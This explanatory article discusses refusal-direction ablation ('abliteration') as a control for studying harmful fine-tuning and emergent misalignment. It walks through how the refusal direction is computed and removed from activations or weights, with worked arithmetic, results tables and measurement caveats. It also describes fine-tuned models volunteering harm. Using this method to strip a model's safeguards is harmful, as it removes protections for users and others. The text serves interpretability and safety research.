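# Language models with the refusal direction removed as a baseline for studying harmful fine-tuning

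## What a model without refusals can tell us about harmful fine-tuning

An ablated model is a chat model that has lost most of its ability to refuse harmful requests because someone deleted one direction from its internal activations. This involves no training on harmful text. Researchers compare ablated models with models that answer harmful requests after further training on harmful examples, to find out what that training added beyond the loss of refusals.

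Comparing a fine-tuned model with one whose refusals have been removed can help show why the fine-tuned model gives harmful answers. Suppose a company takes a chat model that refuses to help with fraud, trains it further on a new dataset, and finds that it now helps. The model may have stopped refusing and started sharing knowledge it already had. It may have learned harmful answers from the new data. It may have acquired a general disposition to do harm, which would also appear in conversations unrelated to fraud. Or the training may have damaged it, so that it produces many kinds of text it would not have produced before, some of it harmful. A single answer to a fraud question is consistent with all four explanations, and so is a count of how many requests the model refused out of a thousand.

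### Safety training and how it comes undone

A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then turn it into a chat model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on chosen examples. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write that this stage aims to make the model follow instructions but refuse harmful ones. The simplest form of safety training pairs harmful queries with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes a familiar side effect to this pairing. Models come to associate refusal with the wording of the training queries, including harmless cues, and then decline innocent questions that share the wording. On this account, refusal is a learned reaction to cues in a request and need not coincide with a judgement that the request is harmful.

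Further training can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Harmful fine-tuning means training a safety-trained model on data that includes compliant answers to harmful requests, or other harmful outputs. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which even a limited amount of this training substantially weakened a model's safety.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that complied with 0.7% of their harmful test requests. After they fine-tuned it on 1,600 examples from one of three general instruction datasets, compliance rose to between 34% and 59%. Compliance stayed below 2% after the same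 amount of training on mathematics word problems or medical exam questions.

Cao and colleagues point out that two different internal states can produce the same refusal rate. A model's internal states may no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones, or they may separate them as well as before while the model refuses less. To tell these apart, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's internal activity. They made 138 benign fine-tunes of eight chat models, and 84 had clearly weakened refusals. In all 84, the probe still separated the two kinds of request from the activity at the end of the request, so these models refused less without losing the distinction. Harmful training data could weaken refusals in the same way and also change something else in the model, which a refusal rate would not show.

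### Directions, and the word "abliterated"

For each token (a word or piece of a word) that a model processes, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases in those numbers. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions.

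Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's activations that governs refusal. They subtracted the model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. The difference gives the refusal direction, and removing it suppresses refusals. Directional ablation sets the activations' component along that direction to zero and leaves the other components unchanged. Weight orthogonalization makes the same change permanently by editing the weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts. Both methods need examples of harmful requests but no harmful answers, and neither involves training, so the model has no chance to learn what a harmful answer looks like.

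Hobbyists took up the method at once. In May 2024 a pseudonymous developer, failspy, released a version of Meta's Llama 3 edited in this way (*Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card*). The card for a later version, reproduced in *Exllama v2 failspy/Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3*, explains the name as a play on "ablate" and "obliterated". The developer coined it to distinguish the model, whose refusals had been edited out, from "uncensored" models, which had been fine-tuned to comply. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, also credits failspy with the word. In the later card, failspy promised "no new or changed behaviour in any other respect", but warned that the model might still refuse or lecture and asked users to report any quirks.

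### Not refusing, complying and volunteering

Suppose a user asks a chat model to write a fake doctor's note so that they can skip work. Any reply that does not decline is a non-refusal, including a convincing note, a note too garbled for any employer to accept, and advice on how to ask a manager for time off. Only the convincing note is harmful compliance, which means providing the harmful content the user requested.

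A model can answer a request without refusing and still not produce anything harmful. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares newer and older open models after attempts to remove their refusals. According to two automatic classifiers, 16.8% of all answers from the edited models were neither refusals nor harmful. A response can also include a refusal and still be harmful. Adam Hadley, writing in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), uses "hedged compliance" for a response that opens with a refusal and then supplies everything the user wanted.

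Anyone who detects refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" will misclassify answers of that kind. Arditi and colleagues used such a search but knew its limits, so they also had a separate model judge whether each answer was harmful. Cao and colleagues sort answers into refusals, deflections (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance and incoherent text. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) replaces the single verdict with two independent scores, one for how far an answer legitimizes the hazardous aim and one for how far it enables it. An answer that scolds the user and then gives working instructions scores low on legitimizing the aim and high on enabling it.

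A second user writes that they are exhausted and asks how to get a day of rest, and the model suggests forging a doctor's note. The first user asked for the forged note, but here the model brought it up. This is volunteered harm, meaning harmful content or advice that the user's request did not call for. A model can also volunteer harm while complying with a harmful request, as when it writes the note that the first user wanted and then proposes padding an expense claim.

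The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task behaves harmfully across a broad range of unrelated questions. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts a response as emergent misalignment only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data. The last condition excludes cases where the model only repeats what it was trained to do, such as when a model trained on risky financial advice gives more of it to someone who asks how to make money quickly.

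"Learned harmful intent" here means a trained tendency to produce harm beyond what the user asks for. Suppose that training on fake notes alone made the model far more likely to recommend forgery to the tired worker, an unsafe shortcut to a home cook and a spiteful reply to someone who had quarrelled with a friend. An observer might well say that the model had learned to mean harm. The term refers only to this pattern of behaviour, not to any inner experience.

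No experiment measures such intent directly. Researchers can only try to infer it from a model's answers, ratings of those answers, its activations and what it says about itself. These self-reports are weaker evidence than they may seem. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that narrowly fine-tuned models often take incompatible stances on introspection and AI safety when researchers sample their answers repeatedly, so such a model may confess to bad intentions in one answer and not in the next.

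### Three models and a subtraction

The baseline design starts from one safety-trained model and makes two others from it. The numbers below are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Model | How it comes about | Harmful answers per 100 ordinary questions (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| O | The safety-trained original, untouched | 0 |
| A | O with its refusal direction removed | 1 |
| F | O after harmful fine-tuning | 20 |

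A minus O estimates the effect of losing refusal, here 1 answer in 100. F minus A estimates what the training added, here 19. Without A, an experimenter would have only F minus O, which is 20, and could not tell how many of those 20 answers any model that had stopped refusing would also give. If A had scored 15, F minus O would still be 20, but the loss of refusals would account for 15 of those answers, leaving 5 as evidence of a learned disposition.

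Ordinary questions separate A from F better than plainly harmful requests do, because models that have stopped refusing tend to respond alike to harmful requests. If A gave harmful answers to 85 requests in 100 and F to 90 (also invented numbers), the difference would be only 5, and it could not have been more than 15 even if F had answered every request harmfully. Ordinary questions give a model nothing to refuse, so we would expect A to score about the same as O, which makes harmful answers from F easier to detect. If A scored well above O, then either the refusal direction also suppresses harm that nobody requested, or the ablation damaged the model in some other way.

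A − O and F − A always add up to F − O, but interpreting them as the effects of two causes is valid only under four assumptions.

One assumption is that ablation removes refusal fully. If A still declines or holds back some of the time, A minus O understates the effect of losing refusal, and the rest of that effect is counted in F minus A as if the training had taught it. The makers of ablated models never guaranteed full removal, and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports that some refusals remain after the procedure.

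Ablation must also change little besides refusals. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) found shifts even on a task that no model refused, and concludes that an ablated model is "not the base model minus refusals". The resulting error could go in either direction. Ablation could make a model careless, which could raise A's score and hide part of the effect of training, or make its answers vague, which could lower the score and exaggerate that effect.

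A and F should also agree to harmful requests equally often. If A answers 60 of 100 harmful requests and F answers 95, F's answers may look worse on average only because they include requests that A didn't answer, quite possibly the most harmful ones. Comparing only the requests that both models answer removes this bias, but the finding then holds only for the milder requests. It is better to start with models that comply at the same rate. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared an ablated model with two kinds of harmfully trained model, all close to the top of the harmfulness scale, and still found marked differences between them in other respects. Those differences are much easier to interpret than they would be if the models refused at different rates.

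The remaining assumption is that the effects add up. Let r be the effect of losing refusals and t the effect of harmful training apart from that loss. If the effects add up, A = O + r and F = O + r + t, so F − A = t. But the two effects may interact. For example, harmful training might produce 4 harmful answers in 100 if refusals stayed in place, losing refusals alone might produce 1, and both together might produce 20. The interaction would then account for 15 of the 20. F − A would still correctly give the 19 that training adds to a model without refusals, but most of those 19 answers would disappear if refusals were restored.

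To detect this, an experimenter would need a fourth model, harmfully trained but with its refusals intact. Such a model is hard to make because harmful training tends to destroy refusals. The method in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, which reinforces refusals during fine-tuning, suggests a way to approximate one, though it is meant as a defence. Additivity also requires that losing refusal through training is equivalent to losing it through ablation. If training disables refusal in a different way, r is not the same quantity in both models.

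### What the difference still mixes together

If all four assumptions held, the training would account for the 19 answers, but the number would not show how. Some of the effect may come from content, because F has seen harmful answers and can reproduce their substance, just as a model trained on recipes gets better at recipes. Some may come from style, because the same data teach F to start at once, drop the warnings and sound confident. A grader may rate identical advice as more harmful when it comes without caveats. Scoring tone separately from usable help, as the MLCommons benchmark does, would reveal this.

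Another part of the difference between F and A may come from training itself, since F went through many rounds of weight updates and A went through none. Cao and colleagues moved a model's behaviour a long way with 1,600 harmless examples, so some of the difference might appear after fine-tuning on almost anything. The ablated model cannot isolate that part, but a control model trained for equally long on harmless data would help to do so.

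Damage is harder to rule out. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* suggests that many of the narrowly fine-tuned models in common research use are "broken", and contrasts them with frontier models, which rarely contradicted themselves on the same measure. Studies of emergent misalignment do guard against gibberish, since the definition quoted earlier requires a coherence score above 50 as well as an alignment score below 30, both from an automatic judge. But the judge scores each response separately, so a model that gave a fluent, malicious answer on one run and a fluent, kind answer to the same question on the next would pass the coherence test both times. F minus A can't show whether such a model has a harmful disposition or no stable disposition.

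## The original ablation experiment and its comparison with fine-tuning

Arditi and colleagues made the first ablated models to understand how chat models refuse, and they used harmful fine-tuning only as a comparison. They released their paper in June 2024 and presented it that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The experiments covered 13 publicly downloadable chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights.

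The team had posted a preview in April, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, which recounts how they came to the idea. They first looked for a "refusal circuit", the particular components that together produce a refusal, but learned little from the rough outlines they found. So they tried the simpler hypothesis that many different harmful requests produce a common signal inside the model, and that this signal makes it refuse.

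If that is right, erasing the signal should stop refusals and injecting it should cause refusals of harmless requests, and both happened. With the signal injected, Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, declined to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that people can misuse machine learning. The injection result is evidence against the possibility that erasing the signal stops refusals merely by damaging the model, because damage would not explain why adding the signal produces fluent refusals of harmless requests.

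### From two averages to one direction

The signal is in the residual stream, a list of numbers that a transformer (the type of network behind most chat models) keeps for each token. The list begins with starting values for the token, and each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result to it. The model predicts the next token from the final version. The activations discussed in the previous section are snapshots of this list.

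Arditi and colleagues took their snapshots at the end of the prompt, after the user's last word, when the model is about to begin its answer. The refusal direction is the difference between two averages of these snapshots:

r = (average on harmful instructions) − (average on harmless instructions)

They then rescaled r to length 1. Individual harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic, length and wording, but most of those differences cancel out in the averages.

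*Diff in means*, a blog post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, adds a theoretical reason to use the difference between averages. It concerns linear classifiers, which sort inputs by a weighted sum of the activations. If a linear classifier separates two groups better than a constant guess, its weights must point at least partly along the difference between the group averages. Removing that direction makes the averages equal, so no linear classifier can then do better than a constant guess. This result applies to one set of activations at a time. Arditi and colleagues took a direction from one layer and removed it at every layer, which the result doesn't cover.

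The theorem also doesn't establish that the direction represents refusal. The two groups of prompts differ in whether the request is harmful, and the original model refuses one group and answers the other, so the subtraction cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. The April post calls the result a refusal direction for convenience, but acknowledges that it may represent "harm", "danger" or something with no human name. This is a concern for using the ablated model as a baseline, because a model that had lost some internal marker of danger might differ from the original in more than its willingness to answer.

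To remove the direction from an activation x, the researchers measure how far x extends along r and subtract exactly that much:

x' = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. A case with two dimensions shows the arithmetic, although real models have thousands. Take r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and x = (2, 1). Then

- r·x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, so x extends 2.0 units along r.
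- r(r·x) = 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), the part to subtract.
- x' = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6).

As a check, r·x' = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so x' has no component along r. The component of x perpendicular to r is unchanged.

That last property holds only at the moment of subtraction. The next layer takes the altered activations as input, so its output may also change, including in directions that the edit didn't touch. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) observed this in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. When they removed one of two refusal directions at right angles to each other, the model's activations in later layers also pointed less along the other.

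### Why editing the weights does the same thing

Directional ablation as described so far subtracts the component along r from the activations at every layer and token during inference. Weight orthogonalization gets the same result by editing the weights in advance so that nothing added to the residual stream has a component along r. The residual stream is the sum of these additions, so it has no component along r either.

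Suppose the activation (2, 1) is the sum of a starting value of (1, 0) and the outputs of two layers, each (0.5, 0.5). The components of these three vectors along r are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, which add up to the 2.0 found above. Removing the component along r from each vector separately gives (0.64, −0.48), (0.08, −0.06) and (0.08, −0.06), which sum to (0.8, −0.6), the same answer as before.

Each contribution to the residual stream is the output of a weight matrix, so one can apply the subtraction once, to the weights themselves. The model can then no longer write anything along r, and nobody has to intervene while it runs. The result is an ordinary model file that people can copy and share. It runs in the same software as the original and fine-tuned models, which makes it a convenient experimental control.

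### Zero is not the same as harmless

The formula sets the component along r to zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) points out that zero need not mean "no sign of a harmful request". Activations often lie far from the origin, and harmless prompts may have a component along r that is well away from zero.

To continue the example, suppose that harmful prompts average (1.3, 0.9) and harmless ones (0.7, 0.1). The difference is (0.6, 0.8), our r, and the harmless average has a component of 0.5 along it. Ablation sets this component to 0 in every activation, which is below its level on a typical harmless request. Marshall and colleagues propose adding the harmless level back after the subtraction, which would turn the ablated activation (0.8, −0.6) into (1.1, −0.2).

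The correction made an obvious difference in one recurrent network, which differs in design from the transformers in the original experiment. Plain ablation produced strings of meaningless characters, while the corrected version produced readable text. Ablated transformers usually stay fluent, so the overshoot must be tolerable there. But a fluent ablated model could still be in a state that the original model never enters, even on completely harmless prompts.

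### A direction chosen for changing little

Subtracting the averages gives a different candidate direction for each layer and each of several token positions at the end of the prompt. Arditi and colleagues had to pick one per model, and their selection rule affects how to interpret any later comparison with an ablated model.

They wanted the candidate whose removal suppressed refusals most. It also had to cause refusals when added to harmless prompts. And they accepted a candidate only if removing it barely changed what the model did with 32 harmless prompts, which they measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This quantity compares two sets of probabilities over the same options. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart:

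KL(P, Q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the original and ablated models, respectively, give to a particular next token, and the sum runs over all tokens. The average over the 32 prompts had to be below 0.1.

This threshold allows moderate shifts in the model's output probabilities but excludes large ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that the original model starts its answer to a cooking question with "Sure" 90% of the time and with "I" the other 10%. If ablation shifts this to 75% and 25%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25), or about 0.07, and the candidate passes. At 70% and 30%, the divergence is about 0.12, which is too high if the other prompts give similar results.

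The researchers computed the divergence only at the last token of the prompt, so it covers the probabilities for the first token of the answer and nothing after that. Two models may be equally likely to open with "Sure" and then give different advice.

An ablated model therefore stays close to the original on harmless prompts partly because the researchers filtered out directions with high divergence. A low divergence shows that they found a direction that passes this filter, not that refusal is inherently separate from everything else in the model. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), which used the same procedure on several newer models, also attributes the chosen direction's low divergence to the filter.

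The filter rejects more candidates in some models than in others. When Wollschläger and colleagues applied the original rule to Qwen 2.5 7B, only one candidate passed, and most of the others changed the answers to harmless prompts too much. Choosing one of those only for its effect on refusals would have produced a working jailbreak but a poor baseline. The original team's April post describes choosing a candidate only by how well it suppressed refusals. The filter came with the June paper, so one can't assume that every "abliterated" model on the internet was made with it.

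None of this is a fault in the experiment, and the filter improves the control. But the resemblance is not a discovery, and it may not hold past the first token or for prompts unlike the 32 the researchers used.

### What happened to refusals and to ability

Removing the chosen direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests in all 13 models. But ablation only partly removes refusal in some later models, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several components of refusal remain afterward.

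Arditi and colleagues gave the original and ablated models the same standard tests to see whether ablation had removed anything else. Scores on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) were largely unchanged. But ablation lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Every model in the paper's main table dropped by between 1.0 and 3.5 points, and the largest drop across all 13 models was 5.9 points.

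"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" attributes the lower TruthfulQA scores after ablation to the fact that many of the test's questions resemble requests that models refuse, including those in its categories on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. A safety-trained model may avoid false answers to these questions partly through the same caution that makes it decline harmful requests. Removing that caution would then lower the model's score without reducing its knowledge.

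In support, they cite an earlier fine-tuning study, *Shadow Alignment* (2023), which undid a model's safety training with 100 harmful examples and an hour on one graphics processor. TruthfulQA scores also fell in that study, so the drop is less likely to be specific to ablation. But fine-tuning could lower the score for a different reason, for instance by teaching a model to go along with whatever a question assumes.

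Wollschläger and colleagues later produced evidence that bears on the explanation more directly. They searched for a refusal direction by trial and correction instead of subtracting averages. The search rewarded a direction for removing refusals and penalized it for changing the model's answers to harmless instructions, over the first 30 or so tokens and not just the first one. On a standard set of harmful requests, the directions that they found worked about as well as the original kind. Success rates were within 2.5 points of each other in all seven models. The TruthfulQA scores were not the same:

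| Model | Unmodified | Original kind of direction removed | Searched-for direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Removing the original kind of direction lowered scores by 5.6 points on average, while removing a direction found by search lowered them by 3.1. The researchers calculated that their method reduced the drop by 40% in a typical model.

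If the whole drop came from the absence of refusal, two directions that remove refusals equally well should cause the same drop. They don't, so some of the drop probably comes from other things captured by the difference between averages. Another possibility is that the two kinds of ablated model match only on plainly harmful requests, and that removing the searched-for direction leaves some milder caution in place, which may help with a question about a conspiracy theory. Either way, two researchers could each remove "the refusal direction" from the same model, see the same compliance, and have baselines that differ by several points in how often they repeat falsehoods.

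Even without harmful training, an ablated model may do somewhat worse than the original on questions about health myths or politics. This matters to anyone who uses such questions to test for harm the user didn't ask for.

### Ablation beside fine-tuning on Llama-3 8B

The paper also contains a small version of the three-model comparison. Arditi and colleagues made two versions of Llama-3 8B, a small chat model from Meta. They ablated the refusal direction in one and fine-tuned the other on data that included 243 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Then they scored the original and both versions on harmful requests in two ways. The refusal score is the share of answers that contain a stock refusal phrase. The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, an automatic safety classifier from Meta, labeled safe.

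| Llama-3 8B | Refusal score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Fine-tuned on harmful pairs | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The model with the refusal direction removed and the fine-tuned model have practically the same refusal score. The experiment was meant to test whether deleting one direction could do what fine-tuning was already known to do, and the result showed that it could.

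The two columns measure different things. For every 100 requests, the ablated model refused about 1 and gave about 15 safe answers, so at least 14 answers contained no refusal phrase but were still classified as safe. The fine-tuned model gave about 8 such answers. These answers could be vague, wrong or irrelevant, or they could be refusals worded in ways the phrase list didn't include.

The remaining gap, 0.15 against 0.08, might come from the training. The fine-tuned model may be more harmful, but the team's standard test set has only 100 requests. With two independent samples of that size, a 7-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Both models answered the same requests, which could narrow the margin by an amount that depends on the individual answers.

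Even if the gap is real, it could come from the content or style of the 243 harmful answers, or from reluctance that ablation left in place. A verdict of safe or unsafe can't distinguish these causes, and it treats a clumsy harmful answer the same as an expert one. Later studies, including *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026), compared the two methods on more models and with finer measures.

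Arditi and colleagues also used cross-entropy loss to measure how well the three versions of Llama-3 8B predicted ordinary text. The model reads a passage it didn't write and assigns a probability to each token before seeing it. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower loss means better prediction. On general text, both altered models had losses close to the original's, so neither method had severely damaged the model's language ability.

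### Why these scores say little about disposition

The two scores and the losses cannot reveal a learned tendency to do harm, although people often cite results of this kind as if they could.

The refusal and safety scores were measured only on harmful requests, so they can't show whether a model produces harmful content that the user didn't ask for. About 85 of the ablated model's 100 answers were already unsafe, which also left little room for the fine-tuned model to score worse.

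The loss on ordinary text has a different weakness. It measures only how well the model predicts existing text, so the model never has to choose a response to a user. It is also an average over a great many tokens, nearly all of them unremarkable. A model that recommends forging a doctor's note in one conversation out of fifty could still predict ordinary text so well that its average loss is indistinguishable from the original's. A rise of 0.05 in the loss means that the model typically gives the correct token about 5% less probability, but the figure doesn't show whether the model became slightly worse at prediction in general or acquired a specific new behavior.

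None of this is a flaw in the original paper, which was about refusal. Arditi and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the fine-tuned Llama-3 8B had a harmful disposition, and it may have had a strong one or none at all.

### Flat Earth, and two looks at the persona

The closest the paper comes to the subject of disposition is in a handful of answers that the authors reproduce in the appendices.

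In one example, the ablated version of Llama-3 70B, the larger model in that family, was asked for evidence that the Earth is flat. A safety-trained model may treat this as a request for disinformation. The ablated model did not refuse, but it explained that the Earth is not flat instead of providing the evidence.

An answer like this gets a refusal score of 0 because it contains no refusal, and it counts as safe because it contains nothing harmful. Some of the 14 or so Llama-3 8B answers that were neither refusals nor harmful may have been of the same sort. In this case, the ablated model didn't refuse, but it still told the user they were wrong. If ablation had made it say whatever the user wanted to hear, it would probably have made up a proof. Fine-tuning might have had a different effect, since a model trained on examples in which the answer always supplies what the request asks for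 could learn to do so here too. This is a guess, because the original experiment reports no such test on this prompt.

The other answers come from a set of checks on whether ablation had changed the general manner of Llama-3 8B. On harmless prompts, the original and ablated models gave nearly identical answers, often with the same wording, as they should if the ablated model is to be a clean baseline. This comparison goes further than the KL filter because it covers whole answers, while the filter covers only their first token. It is not fully independent of the filter, however, since answers that begin alike are more likely to continue alike.

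When asked about its own policy on refusing, the ablated model gave incoherent explanations. It may need the refusal direction to describe refusals as well as to produce them. Alternatively, it may have learned in training to describe itself as an assistant that declines harmful requests, a description that no longer fits its behavior. A few paragraphs of output are not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

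Comparing an ablated model with a fine-tuned one by their self-descriptions can be misleading. If an experimenter asks both whether they would help with a crime, and the fine-tuned model answers with a clear yes while the ablated model rambles, the difference may come from ablation damaging the model's ability to answer that question, rather than from anything fine-tuning taught.

All these checks rest on very few examples, which the authors generated by greedy decoding. In greedy decoding the model always takes the most probable next token, so it gives the same answer every time it gets the same prompt. This is a good way to compare two models without the noise of random sampling, but it hides anything a model does only occasionally. A model that gave a cruel reply to some question one time in five when sampled randomly could give only pleasant replies under greedy decoding, however often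 one repeated the question. To find volunteered harm at a rate of a few per cent, an experimenter needs many ordinary questions and many randomly sampled answers to each, from both the ablated and the fine-tuned model.

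## Whether ablation removes refusal completely and changes nothing else

An ablated model can stand in for the same model without refusals only if ablation removes refusal completely and leaves the rest of the model's behavior intact. The original experiment nearly eliminated refusal in Llama-3 8B, lowering its refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01. On other models, ablation has often left much more refusal, and researchers have since found that it also changes behavior on tasks with nothing to refuse.

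### How much refusal is left

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* measured how often 32 edited versions of eight chat models still refused harmful requests. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families and had between 22 and 32 billion weights each. Every version was given the same 972 requests, and WildGuard, an automatic classifier, labeled each response as a refusal or not. The unedited models refused 80% of the requests on average. The 24 versions made by removing one or more directions still refused 39% on average. The other eight were made with a more general kind of weight edit.

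That average covers a range from 4% to 90%. The 90% comes from a version of Gemma 4 that refused 89% before the edit, so the edit had failed. OLMo 2 still refused 4%, 27% or 34% of the requests, depending on the variant of direction removal. Results can differ even with the same variant. When the study repeated every search for the best edit on two smaller Qwen models with a different random seed, the remaining refusal rate changed in all ten cases, typically by 9 points and once by 25. Two laboratories could therefore ablate the same model by the same procedure and get noticeably different baselines.

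Some refusal remains because edits are restricted to avoid changing the rest of the model. Like the original experiment, the study limited how far an edit could change the first token of answers to harmless prompts. In 15 of the 24 searches for directions, this limit ruled out an edit that removed more refusals, typically 24 more per 100 practice prompts. The study also tested eight public ablated models. Four of them refused less than any version the study had made from the same original model, but their probabilities for the original's answers to harmless prompts had also shifted further. Anyone who needs a baseline has to decide how much leftover refusal to accept in exchange for fewer other changes.

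The finding that 16.8% of answers were neither refusals nor harmful uses WildGuard to label refusals and a second classifier, built for the HarmBench test set, to label harm. With these labels, about 32% of answers from the 32 edited versions were refusals, 51% were harmful and 17% were neither. If WildGuard labels harm as well, only about 38% were harmful and 30% were neither. Among non-refusals, the HarmBench classifier labeled 75.1% harmful and WildGuard 55.8%.

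Whether the answers became more harmful after editing also depends on the classifier. When unedited models answered these requests, the HarmBench classifier labeled 79.0% of the answers harmful and WildGuard labeled 29.6% harmful. After editing, the harmful share of non-refusals fell slightly according to the HarmBench classifier and nearly doubled according to WildGuard. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of editing on a given answer, because the unedited models answered far fewer requests, probably the milder ones. A researcher who compares an ablated model with a fine-tuned one by the harmfulness of the average answer could also reach opposite conclusions with different classifiers.

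The study did not have humans check the classifiers' labels, and the classifiers may be less accurate on edited models than on ordinary ones. It also cut answers off after 512 tokens. About two thirds of the non-refusals reached that limit, so some answers counted as harmless might have become harmful if they had continued.

Edited models also often do what the user asked but still add a disclaimer. A search for stock refusal phrases flagged 39.9% of full answers, while WildGuard classified 31.5% as refusals. When the search covered only the first 100 tokens, it flagged 32.0%. Most of the excess came from words like "illegal" or "harmful" late in long answers that WildGuard classified as compliant. If fine-tuning removes these disclaimers, part of the difference between edited and fine-tuned models will be stylistic.

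*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared small models from different families. Removing one direction from the weights cut refusals on a separate set of harmful requests from 57.5% to 0% in OLMo 3 and from 100% to 0% in Qwen 2.5, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama 3.1. No single direction worked in a fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The best candidate that left the text coherent reversed 4% of refusals. Another reversed 88%, but only by turning the output into nonsense.

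Ablation didn't change the measurements of the models' internal activity, even in Llama. A probe could detect moral content in a text with 100% accuracy before and after ablation, and this content occupied five dimensions both times. This is limited evidence that ablation changed nothing else, because accuracy could stay at 100% despite a small loss of moral information. Reblitz-Richardson also trained a new probe on each ablated model, so the result shows that the information is still there, but not that the model still uses it in the same way.

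The method of removal also matters. Editing OLMo 3's weights along the refusal direction removed every refusal. But when Reblitz-Richardson instead subtracted the direction from the activations after one layer, refusals rose from 62% to 78%. The model newly refused 33 of 100 harmful requests and newly answered 17, all in coherent text. A description of a baseline is therefore incomplete unless it states how the direction was removed.

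### What a half-ablated baseline does to the subtraction

The baseline design estimates the effect of harmful training as F − A, the fine-tuned model's rate of harmful answers minus the ablated model's. Suppose that a share s of the original refusals survives ablation, and that each request is either completely freed or not affected at all. The incomplete model, A′, then falls between the original and a fully ablated model:

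A′ = sO + (1 − s)A

Putting A′ in place of A gives

F − A′ = (F − A) + s(A − O)

The second term is the error, the part of the refusal effect wrongly attributed to training. In Llama 3.1, s was 47.5/90, or about 0.53. The table below uses s = 0.5 and invented rates per 100 answers.

| Invented case | O | A | F | A′ | F − A | F − A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 5 | 85 | 90 | 45 | 5 | 45 |
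| Ordinary questions, losing refusals matters little | 0 | 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 19 | 19.5 |
| Ordinary questions, losing refusals matters a lot | 0 | 15 | 20 | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 |

On harmful requests, the half-ablated baseline makes a 5-point difference between the two models look like 45 points. On ordinary questions, the error is negligible if losing refusals has little effect there, as in the middle row, but we need the ablated model to find out whether that is the case. In the last row, losing refusals causes most of the harm, and with the incomplete baseline we would wrongly attribute most of it to training. The error therefore grows with the effect of losing refusals, which the baseline is meant to measure.

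If s is known, one could try to correct for this with A = (A′ − sO)/(1 − s), which recovers the 15 in the last row from 7.5. The correction works only if the surviving refusals are spread evenly across requests, and in Llama they probably aren't. After ablation, that model complied with 95% of a set of borderline requests, up from 70%, but still refused nearly half of the plainly harmful ones. On ordinary questions, s can't be measured because there is nothing to refuse, so the experimenter would have to assume that the value from harmful requests also applies there.

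It is safer to report how often the baseline still refuses alongside every comparison, and to treat a difference on harmful requests as uninformative when it still refuses often. Using only model families in which refusals disappear would also avoid the problem, but the conclusions would then apply only to those families.

### Changes on harmless prompts

Ablation is meant to change some responses to harmless prompts, because it should also stop the model from refusing innocent questions. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, the original models refused between 4% and 22% of 350 harmless prompts, and the ablated versions refused between 0% and 7%.

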